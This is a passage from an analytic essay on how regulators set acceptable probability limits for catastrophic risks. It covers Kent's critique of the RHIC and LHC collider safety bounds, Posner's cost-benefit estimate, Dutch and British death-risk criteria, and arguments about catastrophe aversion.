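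Kent's criticisms led Busza and colleagues to remove the remarks. In their revision, they say they do not attempt to decide what upper limit on the probability is acceptable. Kent understood that the US government had authorised RHIC based partly on the first version, and he knew of no effort by Brookhaven to seek approval again. In April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to the original. According to *The Black Hole Case*, press interest declined once the safety reports came out and did not recover when the errors became known.

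### Expected deaths at the bounds

Kent multiplied the bounds by 6 billion, the world's population at the time. The table shows the results for a ten-year run.

| Evidence and assumption | Highest probability of catastrophe | Expected deaths at that probability |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, iron nuclei at lower energy | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| Supernovae, fast destruction | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
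| Moon, gold striking iron at lower energy | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
| Moon, iron nuclei at RHIC energy | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

The journal version of Kent's paper doubled the last probability by mistake, and he corrected it in 2015. A limit of 1,000 expected deaths a year allows 10,000 over ten years, so RHIC would meet the limit under the first two bounds but exceed it under the others.

These figures are upper bounds, not predictions, so the true probability may be far lower. Kent accepts that if current theory is right, the risk from strangelets is exactly zero. To test whether a bound is low enough, he supposes that the probability really is that high and asks whether one would still go ahead. If not, the bound alone is not enough, although it might be enough together with the theory. He deliberately leaves open whether the theory is convincing by itself. Kent's paper shows that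 the bounds were too weak to justify the reassurance people had drawn from them. It does not show that Busza and colleagues were wrong to recommend starting RHIC, because they came to rest their case mainly on theory.

RHIC started in 2000 without destroying the Earth, but this hardly tests the bounds. Even if the probability of destruction were 1 in 100,000 per decade, the Earth would have had a 99.999% chance of surviving the first ten years.

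### If the deaths were certain

Most people have no intuition about whether a 2 in 100 million chance of killing everyone is small enough. Kent therefore asks a question that doesn't involve probabilities. If RHIC were certain to kill exactly N members of the public, say through a radiation hazard, what is the largest N at which it would still get permission? He guesses that most people would answer less than about ten, and he thinks the experiment clearly would not have been allowed if it were certain to kill 120.

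The argument sets a limit on expected deaths from this one experiment. If the limit is ten deaths over the whole run, the probability of killing 6 billion people can be at most 10 divided by 6 billion, or about 1 in 600 million. Only the most optimistic bound in the table meets this limit. Kent would call the risk negligible, rather than just acceptable, only if expected deaths were well under one, which requires a probability well below 1.6 in 10 billion.

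To move from certain deaths to a gamble, Kent needs two assumptions from standard risk analysis. The first is that a gamble is no better than a certain loss of the same average size. The second is that N deaths are at least N times as bad as one death. Together they imply that a 2 in 100 million chance of killing 6 billion people is at least as bad as killing 120 people for certain.

Someone could coherently reject this argument. If Brookhaven knew that its collider would kill 120 people, running it would seem much more like killing them than taking a remote risk does, so some of the outrage may come from that knowledge rather than the number of deaths. Kent's figure of ten is also his own guess, not based on a survey. But anyone who would refuse 120 certain deaths and accept the remote risk has to explain why the difference matters so much, which the early defenders of the bounds had not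 done.

### From radioactive waste to one in a million billion

Kent also derived a much lower figure from existing safety policy. Britain's National Radiological Protection Board required the operators of a disposal site for solid nuclear waste to keep the risk of serious harm to health below 1 in 100,000 a year, and to keep reducing it until it fell below one in a million. It set a separate limit of one in a million a year for unlikely natural events that could cause serious harm. These limits apply to the people most at risk, who usually number from a few to a few hundred, and Kent says such events would typically kill fewer than ten. He summarises the policy as allowing at most a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing about five people.

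That is five millionths of an expected death a year. Dividing by 6 billion people limits the yearly probability of killing everyone to slightly less than 10⁻¹⁵, or one in a million billion. Even the most optimistic bound from the Moon, spread over ten years, is 2,000 times too high, and the weakest is a billion times too high. If future generations also count, Kent's limit falls to about 10⁻²².

This derivation is much less convincing than the certain-death test. The waste rule limits the risk to individuals in a small group, but Kent turns it into a limit on total deaths. If the rule were applied to a collider as a limit on individual risk, it would permit a one in a million chance each year of killing everyone, which is 6,000 expected deaths a year. The rule therefore supports a limit of either 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻¹⁵, depending on whether it is taken to protect each person or to limit total deaths.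 Kent's case against relying on the bounds does not depend on the 10⁻¹⁵ figure, because the certain-death test already rules out most of those bounds.

### Objections and Kent's answers

Álvaro De Rújula, one of Dar's co-authors, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. Kent replied mainly with sarcasm, inviting anyone who automatically trusts scientists on risk to consider the comment, but he also argued that a probability alone leaves out what is at stake. A 2 in 100 million risk of dying is comparable to an American's yearly risk of dying in a shark attack, and people rightly ignore it. But nobody treats a one in a thousand chance of losing a dollar like the same chance of losing a million dollars. De Rújula would have had a better point if he meant that 120 is only an upper limit on expected deaths, as Kent himself correctly says.

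Kent is more sympathetic to the complaint that he ignored the benefits of the research. He accepts that 10⁻¹⁵ may be too strict, because RHIC might contribute to a discovery that saves a great many lives, and the probability of that need not be small compared with 10⁻¹⁵. The complaint does not affect the certain-death test, because people who would refuse to let RHIC kill 120 people have already taken its benefits into account. Benefits also can only make a risk worth taking, not negligible, and Brookhaven had not argued that RHIC's benefits justified its risk.

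Others feared that such strict limits would stop collider experiments and much else. Kent thought this fear was premature. Regulators already used bounds of one in a million, and nobody had shown that much lower bounds could not be achieved for particular kinds of catastrophe. He suggested that more theoretical work and cautious preliminary experiments could almost certainly have improved the bounds at RHIC a great deal. He admitted that some interesting experiments might be delayed or never happen. He also accepted that people would have to reconsider a consistent policy if it proved impossible, but thought they should wait for specific examples.

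A related objection is that people often accept danger for the sake of other things they value, so perhaps humanity should too. Kent found this arguable, but he defended counting lives because people agree more widely on their importance than on that of any alternative.

The asteroid test was popular with some policymakers at Brookhaven and CERN. An asteroid 10 kilometres across hits the Earth about once in 100 million years and might well wipe out humanity. Given some doubt about that, the natural risk of extinction from asteroids is between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion a year. Under the test, an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than about 1 in a billion a year or, in a stricter version, far smaller. Dar's main bound, at 2 in a billion a year, narrowly fails. The most optimistic bound from the Moon passes easily, and the weakest one fails by a factor of a thousand.

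Kent objects that one risk does not justify adding another. Everyone now alive will very probably die within 120 years, but an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not excuse itself by saying that far more people die naturally. The risk from asteroids is also not unavoidable, since people can look for them and try to deflect them. In 2022, NASA showed that deflection is possible by using a spacecraft to change a small asteroid's orbit.

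The test also depends on which asteroids one counts. Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, gives 1,000 to 10,000 expected deaths a year from asteroids of all sizes, most of them from the rarer, larger impacts. A collider that could kill 6 billion people would match that total if its yearly probability of catastrophe were between about 1 in 6 million and 1 in 600,000, a far looser limit than 1 in a billion. Kent said that many thoughtful people found the test reasonable, but he denied that there was enough agreement on it to justify basing policy on it.

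### Posner's cost-benefit calculation

Richard Posner, an American judge and law professor, did try to weigh RHIC's benefits against its risk in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*, which Parson's essay reviews. Posner started with benefits of $250 million per year of operation. Subtracting the collider's $1.7 billion cost left a net gain of about $400 million in present value.

He then estimated the cost of human extinction. He doubled the 6 billion deaths to allow for future lives and valued each life at $50,000, for a total of $600 trillion. With a probability of 1 in 10 million a year, the expected loss is $60 million a year, or about $500 million over ten years after discounting at 3%. Subtracting this from the gain of $400 million left a net loss of $100 million.

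Parson shows that the expected loss depends heavily on the assumptions. Posner valued a life at $50,000, about a hundredth of the usual value of a statistical life in rich countries. He applied this reduction only to risks below one in a million, and Parson finds no good reason for it. A more conventional value would multiply the expected loss by between 40 and 100. On the other hand, Posner chose his probability from between the two teams' upper bounds, so it was not an estimate of the actual risk. With the yearly version of Dar's bound, 1 in 500 million, the expected loss drops to $10 million, and with the most optimistic Brookhaven bound it drops to $10,000. Parson concludes that the numbers are too easy to change to settle the matter, which is ultimately a conflict between prudence and the ambition to extend human knowledge.

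A death limit removes the need for two of Posner's doubtful numbers, the value of a life and the value of the physics, but it still requires the probability of catastrophe. His probability of 1 in 10 million a year gives 600 expected deaths a year, while 1 in 500 million gives 12, so a regulator with a limit of 100 would have to know which probability to believe.

The Harvard physicist Gary Feldman objected to risk-benefit analysis of colliders, writing to The Harvard Crimson that such analysis is "only useful if the risk is non-zero". Bethe had said much the same about igniting the atmosphere.

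### The Large Hadron Collider

The supernova argument was weaker for CERN's next machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), because cosmic rays with the energy of its beams are much rarer. Dar and colleagues calculated in 1999 that the safety margin would be about 53,000 times smaller than at RHIC. Their bound of 2 in a billion a year would become about 1 in 10,000, which allows 600,000 expected deaths a year. They advised CERN to look for better arguments. They also noted that if iron nuclei are as good as lead at making strangelets, the bound would fall by about 11 orders of magnitude, which would bring it to roughly 10⁻¹⁵ a year, Kent's figure for radioactive waste.

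Ellis, Giudice and colleagues updated CERN's safety case in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), shortly before the LHC started. They calculated that cosmic rays had already produced the equivalent of the LHC's whole programme of proton collisions about 100,000 times on Earth, a billion times on the Sun, and 10³¹ times across the visible universe, with no sign of a disaster.

They did not convert these counts into probabilities, but a rough conversion is easy. If nature has run an experiment n times without a catastrophe, the chance per run is probably not much above 1/n. The Earth's record then gives a bound of only about 1 in 100,000, the same as the weakest Brookhaven bound. It is also doubtful evidence, because we could not have observed a catastrophe that destroyed the Earth. The record of the whole universe gives 10⁻³¹, which would meet even Kent's strictest figure. But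 that bound holds only if the cosmic collisions are equivalent to the LHC's, and for some hazards the problem of speed arises again.

Ellis and colleagues argued that black holes from the LHC would not be dangerous, partly because dense stars have survived. General relativity implies that the LHC cannot make black holes, and theories that do allow them predict that they would decay almost at once. If they were stable and electrically charged, the Earth would have stopped the fast-moving ones made by cosmic rays, and the Earth has survived. Neutral ones might pass through the Earth, but white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop them. If such black holes grew fast enough to be dangerous, they would have destroyed many of the white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers still see.

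Their case on strangelets relied more on theory, with support from RHIC's own data. They compared making a strangelet in a collision between heavy nuclei, at over a trillion degrees, to producing an ice cube in a furnace. Collisions at the LHC would be at least as hot as those at RHIC and contain fewer of the ingredients for a strangelet, so they should be even less likely to make one.

The review concluded that there was "no basis for any conceivable threat". Five members of the CERN Scientific Policy Committee, all physicists, examined the review. One of them, Peter Braun-Munzinger, had co-written calculations of strangelet production that the Brookhaven committee cited. The full committee, which CERN describes as 20 independent scientists from outside the laboratory, unanimously endorsed the findings.

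Kent had also wanted society to agree on an acceptable bound before anyone proposed a risky experiment, and people with no stake in the experiment to take part in the debate. CERN did bring in outside scientists and finish its review before the first beam, but Ellis and colleagues did not say what probability of catastrophe would have been too high to switch the machine on.

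## How is the size of the limit chosen?

The physicists who reviewed the LHC ruled out a catastrophe, but a regulator who can't do so needs a figure for L. Regulators commonly choose one in four ways: look up the risks people already tolerate, allow a small fraction of the risks of ordinary life, copy another industry's limit, or ask the public. The results differ widely, and the loosest figure below would allow a 1 in 7,000 chance each year of killing everyone.

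### Risks people already bear

In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr argued in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* that society had already worked out by trial and error how much danger to accept, so a researcher could infer that level from accident records. Economists call this kind of inference revealed preference. Starr compared deaths per hour of exposure and concluded that people accept about a thousand times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from those imposed on them, such as electricity generation.

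HSE drew its British boundaries in a similar way. Its upper boundary for workers is a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year, roughly the risk in the most dangerous jobs when HSE first proposed the figure. The boundary is ten times lower, at 1 in 10,000, for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them. HSE regards a risk below 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable for either group.

These figures limit individual risk. A Dutch committee that advised the government on flood defences used accident records to propose a limit on total deaths as well. One activity may cause at most 100β expected deaths a year in the Netherlands. The policy factor β is higher for activities that people choose and benefit from, and lower for those that others impose on them. TU Delft gives the values in the first four columns below. The last column multiplies each β by 100.

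| β | Example | Voluntary? | Benefit to those at risk | Expected deaths allowed a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Mountaineering | Yes | Direct | 10,000 |
| 10 | Riding a motorcycle | Yes | Direct | 1,000 |
| 1 | Driving a car | Neutral | Direct | 100 |
| 0.1 | Flooding | No | Some | 10 |
| 0.01 | Factory or petroleum-gas filling station | No | None | 1 |

The committee's full rule also has a term for uncertainty, which makes the rule stricter for rare, large disasters. The figures here omit that term.

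The limit of 10,000 deaths a year for mountaineering, at the top of the last column, is hard to take seriously, because all accidents in the Netherlands killed only 5,562 people in 1976. The values of β come from individual risks (a climber's yearly chance of dying is about 1 in 100). They make much less sense as multipliers for a national total, which also depends on how many people take part. Driving, the benchmark for β = 1, doesn't fit the formula either. The formula allows 100 deaths a year, but Dutch traffic kills about 650 people.

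### Where the Dutch figure of 100 comes from

The formula appears in a 1995 paper by the Delft engineer J.K. Vrijling and others. The 100 was derived ten years earlier, in an October 1985 report from the Dutch public works agency, Rijkswaterstaat, that Vrijling co-wrote. *Some considerations of an acceptable level of risk in the Netherlands* (Vrijling, 1985), a study he wrote for the flood committee that year, combined accident statistics with an economic calculation.

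The Rijkswaterstaat report starts by assuming that people judge the risk of an activity by what happens to people they know, and that each person has about 100 close acquaintances. In 1972 road accidents killed 3,300 of the 13 million people in the Netherlands. At that rate, a person with 100 acquaintances would lose one to a road accident about once in 40 years, which is often enough to notice in a lifetime.

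For the limit itself, the report set aside deaths on the roads and at home. It used deaths in factories, on trains, on ships, in ports and in the fields, which it regarded as involuntary. There were about 200 of these in 1976. The rest is short:

- Dividing 200 by 0.1, then the lowest value of β, gives 2,000 deaths a year for all activities together.
- Sharing the 2,000 among 20 kinds of activity gives 100 for each.

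Each involuntary activity is allowed 0.1 × 100 = 10 expected deaths a year, so 20 of them together are allowed 200, the number of people who had actually died.

The report itself calls the division into 20 "relatively arbitrary". With ten kinds of activity the formula would give 200β, and with forty it would give 50β. The circle of acquaintances doesn't help justify the result either. Two hundred deaths a year among 14 million people means one death in a circle of 100 every 700 years, so nobody could tell from personal experience whether an industry was keeping to the limit.

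Later versions of the table further weakened the link with the accident records. In 1985, β ranged only from 10 down to 0.1. Someone later added 0.01 for imposed risks without changing the factor of 100, which reduced the limit for such an activity from ten deaths a year to one. The versions also classify activities differently. *Loss of life estimation in flood risk assessment* (Jonkman, 2007) reproduces a 1998 table that puts a factory at 0.1 and only the filling station at 0.01, so the limit for a factory is either ten expected deaths a year or one, depending on the table.

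Even so, the formula gives a definite cap on the probability of killing everyone. Such a catastrophe would kill all of the Netherlands' roughly 17 million people, so the limit of 100 expected deaths a year for β = 1 caps its probability at about 6 in a million a year. For β = 0.01, the cap is 6 in 100 million. If every country adopted a limit in proportion to its population, the limits would total about 47,000 expected deaths a year worldwide for β = 1 and 470 for β = 0.01. If the limit of 100 applied to the whole world instead, the cap for β = 1 would be 1 in 80 million a year.

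A cruder version of the method omits β and uses road deaths as the benchmark. Road traffic kills 1.19 million people a year worldwide, according to the World Health Organization's 2023 report on road safety, and no government has banned cars in response. A technology allowed the same number of expected deaths could have a yearly probability of killing everyone of about 1 in 7,000. The Dutch road death rate, applied to the world's population, gives 1 in 26,000. The limit based on the world figure is about four times as high only because roads elsewhere are more dangerous.

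### Fischhoff's objections

In *How safe is safe enough?*, a Delft thesis on Dutch safety policy, Jongejan (2008) observes that revealed preference treats what is as what ought to be. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and his colleagues had already made this criticism at length in the late 1970s and in their book *Acceptable Risk* (1981).

They argued that people may tolerate a risk without finding it acceptable. The fall in Dutch road deaths, from 3,300 in 1972 to 2,200 in 1980 and around 650 now, supports this. The Dutch would hardly have worked so hard to reduce the 1972 toll if they had been content with it. The Rijkswaterstaat report treated death rates as stable, apart from a slight fall due to technical progress, and took this as a sign of consistent preferences. But by its own figures, road deaths fell by a third in eight years.

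Accident records also reflect sensible choices only if people knew the risks they were taking. Most workers who handled asbestos in the 1950s did not know that it might kill them decades later, so their taking the jobs is weak evidence of what risk they would have accepted. The problem is worse for catastrophes, since there is no record of one that has never happened. And by Starr's logic, the nuclear arsenals of the Cold War would show that people accept a real chance of hundreds of millions of deaths, although very few people had any say in whether to take that risk.

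Fischhoff and his colleagues also made the more basic objection that no level of risk is acceptable by itself, because people choose between options and each option carries some risk. A vaccine that kills ten people a year may be worth having if the disease kills thousands. If a second vaccine works equally well and kills one person a year, the first is no longer acceptable, though its risk hasn't changed.

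Jongejan would rather base β on the available substitutes, the cost of reducing the risk and the benefits of the activity than on how voluntary the risk is. One example is a poor man who drives an old, unsafe car to work because he has no other way to get there. The lack of an alternative makes the risk barely voluntary, which implies a low β, but it is also why he accepts a high risk.

Jongejan still defends revealed preference as a way to show that an activity is unusually dangerous compared with similar ones, and so start a debate. That seems right, but the method doesn't seem able to do much more. The objection about alternatives is harder to answer, since it applies to any fixed L, however it was chosen. The best answer is probably a practical one. The company or laboratory that proposes a project usually also chooses what to compare it with, and it can adjust that comparison in its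 own favor more easily than a limit that others agreed on beforehand. Whether a technology's benefits should justify a higher limit is a separate dispute.

### A small share of everyday risk

In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission based its limits on the dangers people already face, rather than on the risks they accept from nuclear power or similar technologies. It wanted reactors to add almost nothing to those dangers. For the average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

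An American's yearly chance of dying in an accident was about 5 in 10,000, so the first goal allows a yearly risk of 1 in 2 million. The cancer goal allows about 1 in 500,000. Such risks are hard to notice even in principle. According to TU Delft, a constant yearly risk of 1 in a million shortens the average life by about a day, while a risk of 1 in 1,000 shortens it by more than three years.

The Commission wrote its goal for prompt deaths for the neighbours of a power station. If 10,000 people live within a mile, the goal allows 0.005 expected deaths a year among them, and a technology limited to that total could have at most about a 1 in 1.6 trillion chance a year of killing everyone. If the goal's limit on risk per person were applied to everyone on Earth instead, it would allow 4,000 expected deaths a year, or a 1 in 2 million chance a year of killing everyone. The rule for nuclear waste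 that Kent used had the same ambiguity between a risk per person and a total.

The choice of background risk matters almost as much. The Commission compared reactor accidents with other accidents, so one might compare a risk of extinction with other extinction risks. A thousandth of the natural risk of extinction from asteroids is between 1 in 100 billion and 1 in a trillion a year. A limit at that level would be at least 50,000 times stricter than a limit of 1 in 2 million.

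Kent's complaint about the asteroid test, that the existence of one danger is no reason to add another, also applies to this method. Accidental deaths in the United States have risen since 1986, largely because of drug overdoses, so a strict 0.1% rule would now perversely let reactors be more dangerous than before. A defender can reply that it would take a thousand such technologies to double the accident risk, and that regulators have more important work than arguing over a thousandth of it. This is a reasonable defence of allowing some small share, but it gives no reason for preferring 0.1% to 1% or 0.01%.

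Berg (2008), in *Quantitative safety goals as a basis for decision making*, reports that nuclear safety goals vary from country to country, and that the dominant opinion is against using them as a strict test of acceptance. Regulators treat them as one factor in their judgement.

### Borrowing a limit from another industry

A regulator can also base its limit for a new technology on what other regulators already require. The appeal is fairness, since a death in a chemical explosion is as bad as a death in a dam failure. For example, HSE based its limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for accidents that kill 50 or more people on the risk that society had been prepared to tolerate from the refineries and chemical works around Canvey Island, on the Thames.

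Industries disagree about what limit to require. The Dutch rule for chemical plants and HSE's limit differ widely, even though both apply to a single industrial site in a rich country on the North Sea. For accidents with 50 or more deaths, the Dutch rule (1 in 1,000 divided by N², where N is the number of deaths) allows a probability of 1 in 2.5 million a year, which is 500 times stricter than HSE's figure. For 1,000 deaths, the Dutch rule allows one in a billion. If HSE's limit falls in proportion to the number of deaths, it allows 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the Dutch figure.

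Flamberg and colleagues (2016) and Sandia National Laboratories (2020) surveyed such limits more widely, and the limits they list for events with 1,000 deaths differ by many orders of magnitude.

Rijkswaterstaat encountered the problem in 1985, when it compared its proposal with Dutch rules for other hazards. It roughly estimated that a flood in the densely populated west of the country had a yearly chance of about 1 in 10,000 and would kill about 10,000 people. That is one expected death a year, well below the ten that β = 0.1 allows. But rules from the province of Groningen and from a national study of liquefied petroleum gas did not permit a disaster with 10,000 deaths at all. Applying those rules to floods would have required immediate improvements to the sea defences.

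Part of the disagreement comes from the units. The Dutch limit for transporting hazardous materials applies to each kilometre of road or railway. Jongejan compares two routes of 25 kilometres. On one, every kilometre just meets the limit. On the other, one kilometre exceeds it fivefold and the remaining 24 carry very little risk. Only the first route passes, although the second is safer overall. A regulator who applies the same figure to whole routes, or to each metre, sets a different limit.

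The cost of reducing risk also differs between technologies. *Is there a Statistical Value of a Life?* (Ale, Hartford and Slater, 2019) suggests that countries spend more per life saved on toxic chemicals than on roads partly because roads are much easier and cheaper to make safer. Jongejan argues that limits on large accidents should vary with the cost of reducing the risk, so a uniform limit would be a mistake even if everyone agreed on the number.

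Copying an existing limit does, however, make it harder for an industry to claim special treatment. A laboratory that wants a limit a thousand times looser than a chemical works should have to explain why. But this argument works best for similar activities, and a technology that could kill everyone isn't much like a chemical works. At HSE's limit, accidents that kill 50 people contribute 0.01 expected deaths a year. Applying the same figure to human extinction would cap its probability at about 1 in 800 billion a year. The Dutch plant rule would cap it at about 1.6 × 10⁻²³ a year. The people who wrote these rules probably had no view about such events.

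### Asking people directly

In 1978, Fischhoff and his colleagues instead asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and to say how safe each should be. The participants generally thought current risks were too high. If their answers reflected what they really wanted, accident records overstate the risk people accept, as Fischhoff's criticism of Starr would predict. The participants accepted more risk from activities they considered more beneficial, but there was little sign that existing risks were higher for those activities.

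Engineers have also taken up the approach. In a Delft master's thesis, *The Cost of Risk Aversion*, Prevaes (2023) set out to elicit people's risk preferences and use them to re-evaluate Dutch flood standards.

A survey can cover events that have never happened and include people whom the market ignores, such as those who live next to a plant but buy nothing from it. But survey answers are often criticised as unreliable. Respondents can ask for more safety without having to pay for it, and few people have an intuitive sense of the difference between one in a million and one in a billion. Members of one civic organisation may not share everyone else's views. Even experts can be inconsistent, as Compton was about the risk of igniting the atmosphere.

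Kent's question about certain deaths avoids the problem of tiny probabilities. His own answer of about ten deaths, if used as a yearly limit for a world of 8 billion people, would cap the yearly probability of killing everyone at 1 in 800 million. Nobody seems to have put his question to a representative sample, though pollsters have asked the public about the risks of AI. Such a survey would be cheap, and varying the wording could test how much the answers depend on it.

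### The limits side by side

The table converts these figures into limits on the yearly probability of killing 8 billion people. If the original rule limits individual risk, the table applies that limit to everyone on Earth. The Dutch figures scale with population, and the last row treats the technology as a single industrial site.

| Source of the limit | Expected deaths a year | Highest yearly probability of killing everyone |
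|---|---|---|
| The world's road deaths | 1.19 million | 1 in 7,000 |
| HSE's upper boundary for the public | 800,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Dutch formula, β = 1 | 47,000 | 6 in a million |
| HSE's "broadly acceptable" boundary | 8,000 | 1 in a million |
| US nuclear goal for prompt deaths | 4,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| Dutch formula, β = 0.01 | 470 | 6 in 100 million |
| Kent's guess about certain deaths | 10 | 1 in 800 million |
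| HSE's limit for one industrial site | 0.01 | 1 in 800 billion |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of more than 100 million. Much of that difference comes from whether a rule is carried over as a risk per person or as a total number of deaths. The rules for individual risk range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2 million, which is fairly narrow for this subject, but they were never meant to limit how many people die in a single event.

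Some rows deserve less weight than others. The road toll includes drivers who chose to drive and who benefit from it, but nobody could opt out of a catastrophe that killed everyone. By the committee's own reasoning, β should therefore be low, so 6 in 100 million is a fairer reading of the Dutch formula than 6 in a million, unless everyone shares in the benefits. With either β, the formula rests on a count of deaths in 1976 and an arbitrary division by 20, and a cap ten times higher or lower would fit the evidence just as well.

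### Who may set the limit?

All four methods of choosing L require someone to decide which risks to compare, and engineers have no special right to make that decision. Jongejan writes that no scientist can claim superior knowledge of which risks ought to be acceptable to all, though scientists can clarify the trade-offs. The Health Council of the Netherlands' *Risk is more than just a number* (1996) leaves the decision about what is tolerable to the government, not the risk assessor. *Acceptable risk as a basis for design* (Vrijling, van Hengel and Houben, 1998) likewise calls the degree of protection "a matter of political choice". So the engineers behind the Dutch formula did not think they had discovered what is acceptable. Jonkman describes the formula as technical advice to policymakers, and wants a public debate about the national limit before anyone divides it among individual sites.

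Ale and colleagues doubt that any formula could settle the size of the limit. They reviewed attempts to find a single monetary value for preventing a death, found that the values vary widely, and concluded that a consistent one cannot be expected. They argue that in many cases the only peaceful alternative is a political debate that ends according to the law, after which people have to accept the decision.

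Politicians can loosen a limit after it has been set. Since the 1980s, Dutch policy has been that nobody should face a yearly risk of death above 1 in a million from such hazards, but *Coping rationally with risks*, a report by the Dutch public health institute RIVM, acknowledges that this has not always been feasible. According to Ale and colleagues, the government later reinterpreted the limit as 1 in 100,000 for floods. For earthquakes caused by gas extraction, it allowed a risk of 1 in 10,000 in existing houses for an indefinite period, which is about three times the risk of dying in traffic. Officially, neither decision was based on cost-benefit analysis, but Ale and colleagues attribute the pressure on the limit mainly to the cost of meeting it.

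The Dutch parliament answers to the people who live behind the dikes or above the gas field, but if a technology could kill everyone, most of the people at risk can't vote in the country that licenses it. European governments run CERN, for example, but a disaster there could have killed people on every continent. Countries could agree on one limit by treaty. Without a treaty, the limit depends on whether countries can stop each other. If every country had a veto, the strictest limit would apply to all of them. If any country could go ahead alone, everyone would be exposed to the risk that the loosest limit allows.

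## Should one large disaster count for more than many small accidents?

Under the bound p ≤ L/N, a thousand deaths in one explosion count the same as a thousand deaths in separate accidents. Dutch regulators treat the explosion as worse. This catastrophe aversion can lower the permitted probability of a very large disaster by a factor of a million or more.

*Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) defines catastrophe aversion as a preference, between two risks with the same expected deaths, for the one whose possible death tolls are less spread out. Someone with this preference would choose the quarries, which kill ten people every year, over the laboratory, which has a one-in-a-million chance of killing ten million.

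### A steeper line

An FN criterion is usually a power law, F ≤ C/N^a, in which the regulator chooses C and a. Increasing a makes the line steeper.

The Dutch line for chemical plants has a = 2 and C = 0.001. If the only possible accident at a plant would kill ten people, the line permits it once in 100,000 years, or 0.0001 expected deaths a year. If the accident would kill 1,000 people, the line permits it once in a billion years, or 0.000001 expected deaths a year. Each death in the larger accident therefore counts a hundred times as much as each death in the smaller one.

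### Adding the standard deviation

The Dutch flood committee built its aversion into the national limit of 100β expected deaths a year, a figure it took from accident records. The full criterion is

E(N) + kσ(N) ≤ 100β

E(N) is the expected number of deaths a year. σ(N) is the standard deviation of the yearly number of deaths, which measures how much the toll typically differs from the average. The committee proposed a weight of k = 3.

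Suppose an activity can cause only one disaster, which kills N people and has a yearly probability of p. The yearly death toll is N with probability p and zero otherwise, so its average is pN and the average of its square is pN². The variance is the average of the square minus the square of the average, which is pN² − p²N², or p(1 − p)N². The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, or very nearly N√p when p is small.

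The square root of a small probability is much larger than the probability itself. For one in a million, it is one in a thousand. The term kσ therefore swamps pN, and the criterion becomes roughly kN√p ≤ 100β, or

p ≤ (100β/kN)²

With β = 1 and all 17 million Dutch people at stake, the plain limit on expected deaths allows a probability of about 6 in a million a year. Adding the extra term lowers the allowed probability to (100 / 51 million)², or about 4 in a trillion, which makes the rule 1.5 million times stricter.

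The table compares the two versions of the national limit with the Dutch line for a single plant.

| Deaths in the disaster | 100 expected deaths a year | With 3σ added | Line for one plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | no cap | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 90,000 | 1 in 100 billion |
| 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 900 million | 1 in a million billion |
| 17 million | 6 in a million | 4 in a trillion | 3.5 in a billion billion |

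The last two columns fall in proportion to 1/N², except in the first row, where p is too large for the approximation. They differ by a factor of about a million, for two reasons. First, the national column uses β = 1, whereas the plant line matches β = 0.03 and is therefore about 1,100 times stricter. Second, the national limit covers every site. If an activity takes place at many independent sites, their variances add, so σ grows with the square root of the number of sites. With 1,000 sites, the cap on p at each one is 1,000 times lower. Together, the two changes turn the national limit into 0.001/N², the line for one plant.

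TU Delft's chapter on safety standards prints the variance as p(1 − p)N, which must be a mistake for p(1 − p)N². The chapter compares a 1 in 100 chance of one death with a 1 in 10,000 chance of 100 deaths, to show that the rarer accident has a much larger standard deviation. The printed formula would give both a standard deviation of about 0.1, so the rule would give no extra weight to catastrophes. With N², the standard deviations are about 0.1 and 1.

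The rule also has the flaw that it can forbid a likely disaster but permit the same disaster when it is certain, because σ measures variability and shrinks as a disaster becomes nearly certain. Take β = 1 and an accident that kills 100 people. If its yearly probability is 50%, E(N) and σ are both 50, so E(N) + 3σ is 200 and the rule forbids the activity. If the accident is certain every year, E(N) is 100, σ is zero, and the activity just passes. Floods are much too rare for this to matter, but the flaw suggests that the standard deviation is a poor measure of what people dislike about catastrophes.

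If L = 1,000 replaces 100β and the disaster would kill all 8 billion people, the cap on its annual probability drops from 1 in 8 million to about 1.7 in a million billion. Kent derived a figure close to this from the rules for radioactive waste, without assuming any aversion to catastrophe.

### Reasons for extra weight

Part of the case for giving large disasters extra weight comes from ordinary risk aversion. A homeowner buys fire insurance even though the premiums exceed the expected loss, because losing a whole house is more than ten times as bad as losing a tenth of one. Economists who model climate disasters often treat society like that homeowner. The comparison works less well for deaths, because each pound lost matters more as a person gets poorer, while the thousandth victim of an explosion loses as much as the first.

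A better argument is that large disasters also destroy things that the survivors need. Rheinberger and Treich discuss the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's comparison of three environmental problems with about 200 expected deaths each. One has a one in a million chance of killing 200 million people, another has a 50% chance of killing 400, and the third is certain to kill 200. Sunstein would deal with the least likely one first, because losing two-thirds of the American population would harm society far more than a million times as much as losing 200 people.

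That seems right, but it doesn't support a line as steep as the Dutch one. Many of the further losses would be deaths among people who could no longer get food or medical care, and an ordinary death limit already covers those if N includes them. The argument also applies only to disasters large enough to threaten institutions. Under the Dutch line, each death in an accident that kills 100 people counts ten times as much as each death in one that kills ten, though neither accident would bring down the Dutch state. If everyone died, no survivors would suffer from the collapse, so any extra weight would have to come from something else, such as the loss of future people.

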